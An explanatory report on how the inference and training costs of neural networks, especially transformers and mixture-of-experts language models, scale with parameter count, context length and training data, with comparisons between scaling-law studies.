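# How the cost of neural networks grows with their size, and how this compares with brains

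## What is being counted: neurons, connections and cost

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating elements and the adjustable connections between them. Nearly all current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are networks of this kind. The basic idea came from the brain, where nerve cells (neurons) signal to one another through junctions called synapses. Engineers have improved artificial networks largely by making them bigger, so the cost of larger networks matters to the companies that pay for them and to anyone who tries to forecast AI by comparing its networks with brains.

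If a neural network becomes ten times larger, does it need ten times as much computing, a hundred times as much, or exponentially more? People give all three answers, but they are often talking about different things. They may measure size by the number of neurons or the number of connections, and they may count the computing needed for a single reply or the months of computing needed to build the model.

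### The parts of a network

Textbooks often call the calculating elements neurons too, but "unit" is safer because it leaves "neuron" for the biological cell. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Most parameters are weights, and each weight is the strength of one connection, so people often liken a parameter to a synapse. By convention, N stands for the number of parameters. In this report, M stands for the number of units in a network or neurons in a brain.

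Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. The simplest design is the fully connected layer. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, the course notes for Stanford's CS231n, explains that every unit in such a layer receives the output of every unit in the previous layer.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The average error is called the loss. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the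 error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this process for D tokens in total. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and each multiplication or addition is one FLOP.

### Linear, polynomial and exponential growth

Suppose a network of size x has cost y. The cost is linear if y = a·x for some constant a, so doubling the size doubles the cost. A power law has the more general form y = a·x^b, where the exponent b determines how steeply the cost grows; linear growth is the case b = 1. A polynomial is a sum of such terms, for instance x² + x, and at large sizes the term with the highest power is much larger than the rest. Computer scientists use "polynomial" more loosely, for any cost that stays below some fixed power of the size.

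In exponential growth, the size x is in the exponent of the cost y, so y = a·c^x, with c greater than 1. Adding a fixed amount to the size then multiplies the cost by a fixed factor. In the last row of the table, the cost doubles whenever the size goes up by ten.

| How cost grows with size | Cost multiplies by, from size 10 to 100 | Cost multiplies by, from size 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 (linear) | 10 | 10 |
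| Exponent 1.5 | 32 | 32 |
| Exponent 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential | 512 | about 10²⁷ |

Under a power law, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the cost by 10^b, whatever the starting size. Under exponential growth, the factor depends on the starting size, and after one or two tenfold increases the cost is beyond any budget. In everyday speech, "exponential" often means little more than "steep", and many people would use it for the row with exponent 2. The distinction matters because a developer with a hundred times the money can afford a tenfold increase under exponent 2, but under the table's exponential rule can add only about 66 to the network's size, whether it started at 100 or at a million.

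The growth of AI computing over time can also be confused with the growth of cost with network size. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that computing power in AI has grown exponentially since 2012, and that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. This yearly growth reflects how much developers chose to spend and how much their chips improved. Cost could still rise only linearly with the size of the network.

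To find an exponent from measurements, researchers plot size and cost on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. A power law is a straight line on this graph, and its slope is b. If a hundredfold increase in size (two steps to the right) goes with a thousandfold increase in cost (three steps up), the slope is 3/2. An exponential curve bends upwards on such a graph and becomes straight only if the size axis returns to ordinary spacing. Many gentle curves look straight over a short range, so an exponent deserves more trust when the data span a wide one. By this measure, the power laws of Kaplan and colleagues are better supported for the number of parameters, where the data span six factors of ten, than for the amount of training text, where they span little more than two.

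### From units to parameters

The number of parameters a unit adds depends on how many inputs it has. *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a textbook by Sebastian Raschka, gives the example of a fully connected layer with five inputs and three outputs, which has 5 × 3 = 15 weights and 3 biases, or 18 parameters in total. A single unit that reads a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 120,000 weights.

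When a layer of m units is fully connected to another layer of m units, there are m² weights and m biases. That makes 1,001,000 parameters when m = 1,000 and 100,010,000 when m = 10,000. Ten times as many units means about a hundred times as many parameters, because each layer has ten times as many units and each unit connects to ten times as many in the other layer.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, follows the same arithmetic with a different constant. It turns each token into a list of m numbers, where m is the width of the model, and sends the lists through ℓ layers, where ℓ is its depth. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the list for one token take in information from the lists for other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each list separately. The attention part uses four tables of weights, each with m rows and m columns, which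 makes 4m² parameters. The feed-forward part expands the list from m numbers to 4m and shrinks it back to m, which takes two tables of 4m² each. Together that is 12m² per layer, and so

N ≈ 12·m²·ℓ.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives it 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied a slightly fuller version of this calculation to every model in the GPT-3 family. The results were within about 1% of the published figures, with one exception that the post's author suspects is a misprint in OpenAI's table. The factor of 12 depends on design conventions. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, shows that many newer models use three tables in the feed-forward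 part. At the same proportions, this would make 16m² parameters per layer, which still grows with the square of the width.

Each layer contains some fixed multiple of m units (the middle stage of the feed-forward part alone has 4m), so the number of units M is proportional to m·ℓ. What ten times as many units do to the number of parameters then depends on where the new units go:

- If only the width grows, m rises tenfold and N a hundredfold. Parameters grow as the square of the unit count, N ∝ M².
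- If only the depth grows, N rises tenfold, so N ∝ M.
- If width and depth grow in proportion, each rises by the square root of ten, about 3.16. N then rises by 3.16² × 3.16, or about 32, which is N ∝ M^(3/2).

Developers mostly do something close to the third. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, compared the shapes of several model families and found that the ratio of width to depth clusters around 64, close to the value at which their theory predicts the lowest loss for a given number of parameters. By their estimate, any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove, by less than 5%, so the ratio can vary without much harm. In the GPT-3 family it doubles from 64 to 128, as the smallest member has 12 layers of width 768 and the largest has 96 layers of width 12,288. The largest therefore has 8 times the depth and 16 times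 the width, which gives it 128 times the units and 2,048 times the parameters. Across this range, parameters grow as the number of units to the power 1.57, a little above 3/2.

Popular writing tends to skip the conversion between neurons and parameters. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, goes straight from neuron counts in animals to "AIs with more neurons", and mentions parameters as a related quantity. The conversion matters little for Alexander's question, which is why more of either should help, but it matters a great deal for exponents, because they multiply. If a cost grows as N^b, where N is the number of parameters, and N grows as M^(3/2), where M is the number of units, then the cost grows as M^(1.5·b). A cost that is exactly linear in parameters therefore has exponent 1.5 in units.

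A discussion under Daniel Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, a 2020 post about making networks understandable, shows how counts of neurons and parameters get mixed. One reader guessed that training cost rises faster than linearly, because more neurons mean a larger space of parameters to search and so more steps to reach a good setting. The reply used two published scaling laws, in which loss falls as the 0.05 power of training cost and as the 0.08 power of the number of parameters, N. Dividing 0.08 by 0.05 gives a cost that grows as N^1.6. This assumes that the two laws can be equated at large sizes, which the commenter called "not at all obvious". The reply added that the number of parameters is polynomial in the number of neurons, so cost could not grow exponentially. That argument holds whatever the right exponent is, since a power of a power is still a power. But the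 growth rate depends heavily on what is counted. With N^1.6, ten times the parameters means 40 times the cost, while ten times the neurons means about 250 times the cost if width and depth grow together.

The number of parameters is a better guide than the number of units to what a transformer can do. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600. By the formula, these have 1.32 and 1.47 billion parameters, but the deeper one has three times as many units. After a correction for the small difference in parameters, their losses were within 3% of each other. No comparable experiment exists for brains, where each neuron has thousands of synapses and nobody can vary the numbers of neurons and synapses separately.

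### Which parameters

The exponent can also depend on which parameters are counted. A transformer's embedding table, which converts each token in its vocabulary into a list of m numbers, grows with m rather than m², so it makes up a large share of the parameters only in small models. It holds about 30% of the parameters in the smallest GPT-3 model and under 1% in the largest, by the count in *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters*. Including the table reduces the growth in parameters from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest from 2,048-fold to about 1,400-fold, and lowers the exponent against units from 1.57 to 1.49. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out because the trends were cleaner that way. The best-known later study, published by Google DeepMind in 2022 and called Chinchilla after the model it produced, counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*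 (2024) attributes most of the disagreement between the two studies' exponents to this choice.

Some networks also use one parameter in many places. In the convolutional networks that CS231n describes, which process images, units that process different parts of an image share the same weights, so there are far more connections than parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is a transformer with many alternative feed-forward blocks, or "experts", in each layer, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. How To Scale Your Model points out that adding experts raises the total number of parameters, while the number used per token, called the active parameters, stays roughly the same. A model with ten times as many total parameters can therefore need hardly any more computation per token.

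### What "scaling" refers to

The word "scaling" is used for several relations, and an exponent for one of them implies little about the others.

Running cost is the computation needed to produce an output, about 2N FLOP per token for an ordinary transformer with N parameters. This matches the rule in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that a pass through most common layers takes about two FLOP per parameter. Training cost is about 6ND FLOP, where D is the number of tokens of training text. Its exponent in N therefore depends on whether developers use more text when they enlarge the model. They choose to do so because a large model trained on too little text makes poor use of its parameters.

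Accuracy is measured by how far the loss falls as the network, the text or the computation grows. This relation can be inverted to show how much more of each a given improvement requires, which turns a small exponent into a very large one. Scaling with task difficulty is different because the problem itself grows, as with a longer sum, a maze with more junctions or a plan with more steps. A network of fixed size may handle short versions and fail at long ones, and for some problems every known method, with or without a neural network, needs time that rises exponentially with the problem's length.

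Energy use depends on the hardware, so two chips can use very different amounts of electricity to carry out the same number of FLOP. Part of that electricity goes into moving numbers between memory and processor, which a FLOP count leaves out. Physiologists can measure a brain's energy use in watts, as engineers do for a data centre, but any FLOP figure for a brain depends on assumptions about which of its processes count as computation.

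## How the cost of running a network grows with its size

For a transformer that uses all its parameters on every token, the arithmetic of inference is close to linear in the number of parameters. For each token, every weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. A fully connected layer with 15 weights and three outputs takes 15 multiplications and 15 additions, counting the three that add the biases. Over the whole network this gives

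FLOP per token ≈ 2N.

The rule ignores a few small amounts of computation. Each unit applies a simple function to its sum, which takes a few operations per unit rather than per weight, so these functions account for a smaller share of the total as the network gets wider. The embedding table takes almost no computation at the input, because the program only looks up one row of it per token.

Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, has 123 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. It therefore needs about 246 billion FLOP per token, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The H100, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, can do up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it could in principle do the arithmetic for that reply in a quarter of a second. Reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes ten times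 as much arithmetic as the reply. A dense model with ten times the parameters would need ten times the arithmetic for both.

### Attention and the length of the text

The 2N rule covers only the work that involves parameters. Attention also compares tokens with each other. In each layer, the network turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much a new token should take from an earlier one, it multiplies the new token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then adds in the earlier token's value, weighted by the result. With lists of m numbers, the comparison takes about 2m FLOP and the mixing another 2m. A token with T tokens before it, in a model of width m and depth ℓ, therefore costs an extra

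4·m·ℓ·T FLOP.

The computation for attention grows linearly with T for one token. Over a whole text it grows with the square of the length, because ten times as many tokens each attend to ten times as many others on average. Attention grows more slowly with model size than the rest of the computation does, in proportion to m·ℓ rather than m²·ℓ. Since N ≈ 12·m²·ℓ, the ratio of attention to the 2N term is T/(6m). Attention exceeds the 2N term beyond about 4,600 tokens in the smallest GPT-3 model (width 768) and about 74,000 in the largest (width 12,288). GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens, so attention added less than 3% in the largest model.

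Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses the same attention term in a detailed model of what it costs to serve language models. The figures given there for Mistral Large 2 imply about 4.3 million FLOP per earlier token:

| Earlier tokens | FLOP from parameters | FLOP from attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 246 billion | 4 billion |
| 10,000 | 246 billion | 43 billion |
| 57,000 | 246 billion | 246 billion |
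| 100,000 | 246 billion | 432 billion |

The two terms are equal for the first token after a text of about 57,000 tokens. They are equal for the text as a whole at twice that length, because the average token has only half the text before it.

Current models accept up to a million tokens, and at that length ordinary attention would take far more computation than the rest of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls the quadratic growth of this computation a prohibitive bottleneck for very long texts. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry, and each new token uses only the entries that a lightweight scoring step ranks highest. Other layers merge many more tokens per entry and use all the entries. At a million tokens, the larger of the two V4 models needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor,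 V3.2, although it uses more parameters per token.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports an even flatter curve: a 256-fold increase in context, from 4,000 to a million tokens, raises the computation needed to generate a token by only a quarter. DeepSeek counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers, so this figure is closer to chip time than to a plain count of operations. Moonshot AI took a different approach with its model Kimi K3, in which 69 of the 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which is based on the released files. The quadratic term is therefore a property of ordinary attention, and designers have found ways to remove most of it.

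### Reading parameters from memory

A chip also needs time to move each parameter from memory to its arithmetic circuits. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 2 takes up 246 GB, so it needs at least four H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. Four chips need about 19 milliseconds to read all the parameters once, but only about 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

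Providers get around this by batching. The chips read each parameter once and apply it to the next token of many conversations at the same time. For b conversations on a single chip, Erdil gives the time per step as the larger of two terms:

time = max( p·N / bandwidth , 2·N·b / chip speed ),

where p is the number of bytes per parameter. The first term is reading and the second is arithmetic. On an H100 with 16-bit parameters they are equal at a batch of about 300. Below that, another conversation adds almost no time, so the cost per token falls in proportion to 1/b. Above it, the arithmetic takes over and the cost per token stays at what the 2N rule implies. Both terms are proportional to N, so in this simple case the cost is linear in parameters either way, but the constant can differ by a factor of 300.

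In practice the range is narrower. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy use of 46 models on Nvidia chips and found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Adding a chip sometimes saved energy too. A single H100 running OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model had room for only 64 conversations at once, while two had room for 2,048 and used 68% less energy per token at their best setting.

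A model can also use each parameter several times per read without serving more users. One way is to process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, which is why Erdil estimates that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, roughly the ratio of OpenAI's prices for its GPT-4o model. The other is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

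Batching doesn't help with the keys and values, because each conversation has its own. Models cache them to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 KB per token, even though groups of 12 attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute attention in parallel) share keys and values. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for each new token of each conversation. With eight or more conversations in a batch, they read more cache than parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, Erdil estimates that reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens. The arithmetic for those tokens would cost about 38 cents on a fully used chip.

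In long conversations, the size of the cache matters more than N. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, compresses the cached keys and values to about 60 KB per token, but this quadruples the arithmetic in attention. The main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4-Flash needs, although the model has almost twice as many parameters. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes storage and data movement as increasingly prominent bottlenecks, now that sparse attention has greatly reduced the arithmetic.

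### Communication between chips and the speed of a reply

When a model runs on several chips, each holds part of every layer's weights. The chips must exchange and add up their partial results before the next step can start. In Erdil's calculation, this happens four times per layer. Each exchange takes microseconds even when it carries little data, and this delay grows with the number of chips. With more chips, reading the weights from memory takes less time, but the exchanges take longer, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower. In a simplified version of the calculation, Meta's Llama 3 70B is fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second, and Google's PaLM 540B is fastest on 79, at 86 tokens per second.

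In this simplified version, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to ℓ^(2/3)·N^(1/3), where ℓ is the depth and N is the number of parameters. Depth has its own exponent because every layer adds exchanges that have to happen one after another. If depth grows as N^(1/4), as it roughly did in the Chinchilla study, time per token grows as the square root of N, so a model with a hundred times the parameters generates tokens a tenth as fast. Google's published best times per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds, which gives an exponent of 0.49 over the whole range. This comparison covers only three sizes, and Erdil warns against making too much of the match, since the factors that the simple version neglects seem to cancel out.

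Cost can grow linearly with N even though time grows only as the square root of N, because the best number of chips also grows as the square root of N. Cost depends on the number of chips multiplied by the time, and that product is proportional to N.

On real hardware, cost rises less smoothly than this. Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. In Erdil's full model, at speeds that customers seem willing to pay for, it costs 4.9 times as much per token with one byte per parameter. With two bytes it costs 14 times as much, because it no longer fits into a server with eight H100s, and chips in different servers have to communicate over slower links. A power law fitted to these two models would have an exponent of 0.9 with one byte per parameter and 1.5 with two, even though the FLOP count is the same in both cases.

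### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, more parameters always mean more arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without a matching increase in arithmetic, because only some of them process each token. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. After a token goes through attention, a router, which is a small table of weights, computes a score for each of the layer's n experts. The k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Without correction, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers penalise uneven use during training or adjust the scores to spread the load.

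In the formula for GPT-3, a layer has 4m² attention parameters and 8m² feed-forward parameters. If 64 experts of 2m² parameters each replace the feed-forward part, and four of them process each token, the layer has 4m² + 128m² = 132m² parameters, eleven times as many as before. Each token still uses only 4m² + 8m² = 12m² of them, so the arithmetic per token stays the same, apart from the small amount the router adds. Using 128 experts would almost double the total number of parameters and again leave the arithmetic unchanged. For these models, the rule becomes 2 FLOP per active parameter.

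In over 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues found that models with a fixed number of active parameters kept improving as the total number grew, even when the experts had 128 times as many parameters in total as were active. Their largest model had only 6.6 billion parameters, though. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, that matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. Parameters that are idle for some tokens therefore still improve a model, but by less than parameters used for every token.

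Nearly all the large open-weight models of 2026 (models whose parameters anyone can download) use this mixture-of-experts design. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest of them when it was released in July. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same counts, according to DonanımHaber's *2,8 trilyon parametreli Kimi K3.1 Pro, en gelişmiş kapalı modellere kafa tutuyor* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government project whose developers increased the number of experts from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameters at 33 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family that includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

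| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Active share | FLOP per token, without attention (billions) | Maker's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 208 | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 98 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 4.8% | 66 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 2.9% | 32 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
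| K2-Horizon, large | 375 | 23 | 6.1% | 46 | *K2-Horizon* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% | 26 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon, small | 36 | 4 | 11% | 8 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon, dense | 32 | 32 | 100% | 64 | *K2-Horizon* |

The count for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash excludes 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory. The model activates only 8 billion parameters per token when it processes a prompt, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of its layers.

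Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs only about 60% as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 50 times as many parameters as the dense K2-Horizon model and needs 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Within a family, the number of parameters used per token rises more slowly than the total. It grows as the 0.77 power of the total between the two DeepSeek-V4 models, and as the 0.75 power between the two sparse K2-Horizon models. These exponents depend on design choices. For example, the step from 192 to 256 experts in A.X K2 added parameters but left the number used per token almost unchanged, which gives an exponent of roughly zero.

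### What the idle parameters cost

An expert that a token doesn't use still takes up memory, and in a large batch some other token will probably need it. Erdil shows that if a fraction s of the experts is active for each token, and the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, a batch of b tokens uses a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^b of the experts. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 experts. One token uses 1.8% of them, but a batch of 200 uses about 97%, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model. Each expert then serves only three or four tokens per read. A batch would need about 17,000 tokens to give every expert the 300 that keep an H100's arithmetic circuits busy.

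Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026) argue in *The qs Inequality* that this can make sparse models more expensive to run than dense ones of the same quality. The idle experts also take up memory that the cache could use, which limits the batch size and makes the problem worse. Let s be the fraction of the sparse model's parameters that are active for each token, and q the size of the equally good dense model divided by the number of those active parameters. The sparse model moves 1/(q·s) times as much weight data per token as the dense one, so it is at a disadvantage when q·s is below 1. For DeepSeek-V3 with a context of 128,000 tokens, they calculate that the dense equivalent would produce 4.5 times as many tokens on the same hardware.

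The inequality is easy to satisfy. By their definitions, q·s is the size of the dense model divided by the total size of the sparse one, so it is below 1 whenever the sparse model is bigger. This is nearly always true, but it matters only when reading weights is the bottleneck. The figure of 4.5 was calculated rather than measured, and it depends on estimates of q that raise a ratio of two losses to the 13th power, so an error of 1% in the ratio changes q by about 14%. Still, the mechanism is real, and training has a similar one. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found that the sparsest design is always best when only FLOPs are counted, but that there is a best level of sparsity once memory and communication are included.

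Measurements on small devices show a smaller penalty. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compares a sparse model with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters to a dense model with about the same active count. The sparse model was about 10% slower on a laptop. On a small Nvidia board with 8 GB of memory, it was 31% slower and used 2.1 times the energy per token. The paper concludes that the resources needed to run a model on such boards follow total parameters, but if that were so, the sparse model should have used about five times the energy. The results fall between what the active and total counts would predict, and the speeds are much closer to the prediction from the active count.

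Energy measurements by Chung and colleagues on data-centre chips are consistent with this. Among the dense models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, energy per token rises with the number of parameters. The sparse model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model, although it does about ten times less arithmetic. The sparse model with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters also does less arithmetic than the dense 32-billion model, but it used more energy because it needs more chips to hold its parameters. It still used far less than a dense 235-billion model would. At moderate text lengths, arithmetic therefore grows linearly with active parameters, while energy follows it only loosely because additional energy use depends on the total number of parameters, the batch size and the number of chips.

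## How the cost of training grows with size

Training begins with the same work as inference, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The training program then carries the error back through the layers. In each layer it multiplies the error signal from the layer above by the weights, which gives the signal for the layer below. It also multiplies the signal by the layer's inputs, which gives the adjustment for each weight. Both steps take one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the way back costs 4 FLOP per parameter and the total is 6. Over D tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues reckoned, this makes

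C ≈ 6·N·D.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training, so the rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would take about ten years to do this much computation. As with inference, the rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens in attention.

If D stays the same, training compute grows in proportion to N. Until 2022, developers kept D roughly constant as they built larger models. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) each processed about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and processed 270 billion tokens. It was three times as large as GPT-3 and took 2.7 times as much compute to train.

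Training cost grows faster with model size if developers use more text for larger models. If the amount of text, D, grows as N^k, where N is the number of parameters, cost grows as N^(1+k).

### The best split between parameters and text

A developer with a fixed training compute C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, described the loss with a formula:

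L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no predictor can be certain what text comes next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to measured losses.

Because C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a formula with only N to choose:

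L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

At the best split, then, the two avoidable parts of the loss are about equal if α and β are. Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

Turning the first relation round gives the cost of a model of a given size:

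C ∝ N^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, the amount of text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so cost grows as N². If α is greater than β, adding parameters reduces the loss faster than adding text does. Text must then grow faster than parameters to keep the two terms in balance, so the exponent is higher than 2.

### From 1.37 to 2

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, for a given amount of training compute C, the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text D grows as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Training compute then grows as N^1.37.

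Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways: they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, found the best model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above to all the runs. The best N grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. On the first estimate, a model with a billion parameters should take 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and one with ten billion should take 1.23 × 10²² FLOP, 102 times as much.

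The table starts from that ten-billion-parameter model, trained on 205 billion tokens, and makes it ten times larger under each rule.

| Rule for the training text | Tokens for 100 billion parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost compared with 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text for every size | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, C ∝ N^1.37 | 480 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | about 23 times |
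| Hoffmann and colleagues, C ∝ N² | 2,050 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Their fitted formula accounts for the difference. It gives Gopher a loss of 0.05 nats (the unit that results from using natural logarithms) from its limited size and 0.22 from its limited training. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.09 and 0.14, a smaller total.

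Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 the newer rule had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had previously followed the older one. The saving was close to zero at small scales, where the two rules agree, because they differ more as compute budgets grow.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a single schedule, which lowered it over about 130 billion tokens, and took many of their measurements long before the schedule ended. A model measured partway through its schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so these measurements made short training look worse than it is.

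Later work found that a bigger cause was Kaplan and colleagues' omission of embeddings from their parameter counts. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song fitted the relation between embeddings and other parameters in the Chinchilla models. By their fit, a model with 1 million other parameters has 4.7 million in embeddings, and one with 100 million others has 22 million. Between these two models, the count without embeddings grows 100-fold, while the full count grows only 21-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does, for small models.

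Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla formula to calculate losses for models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, and analysed them as Kaplan and colleagues would have. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants used, although the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

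*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in training compute. All its models get 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute rises 250-fold from the smallest model in the main list, with 186 million parameters, to the largest, with 2.62 billion, so it grows as the total parameter count to the power of 2.09. Without embeddings, the same two models have 96 million and 2.36 billion parameters, and the exponent is 1.73.

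Porian, Wortsman and colleagues give a fuller account in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 setup and then changed one thing at a time, in over 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

| Setup | N grows as C to the power | Implied exponent of cost in N |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.84–0.86 | 1.16–1.20 |
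| Count the last layer's arithmetic | 0.70–0.71 | 1.42–1.43 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 1.74–1.75 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without lowering the rate | 0.50–0.52 | 1.93–2.01 |

The last layer turns the network's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the size of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. During the warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate climbs to its full value. In the 2020 setup, the warmup took 1.6 billion tokens, more than the small models should have been trained on in total. The batch, the amount of text processed between parameter adjustments, was also too large for the small models, so they got only a few hundred adjustments.

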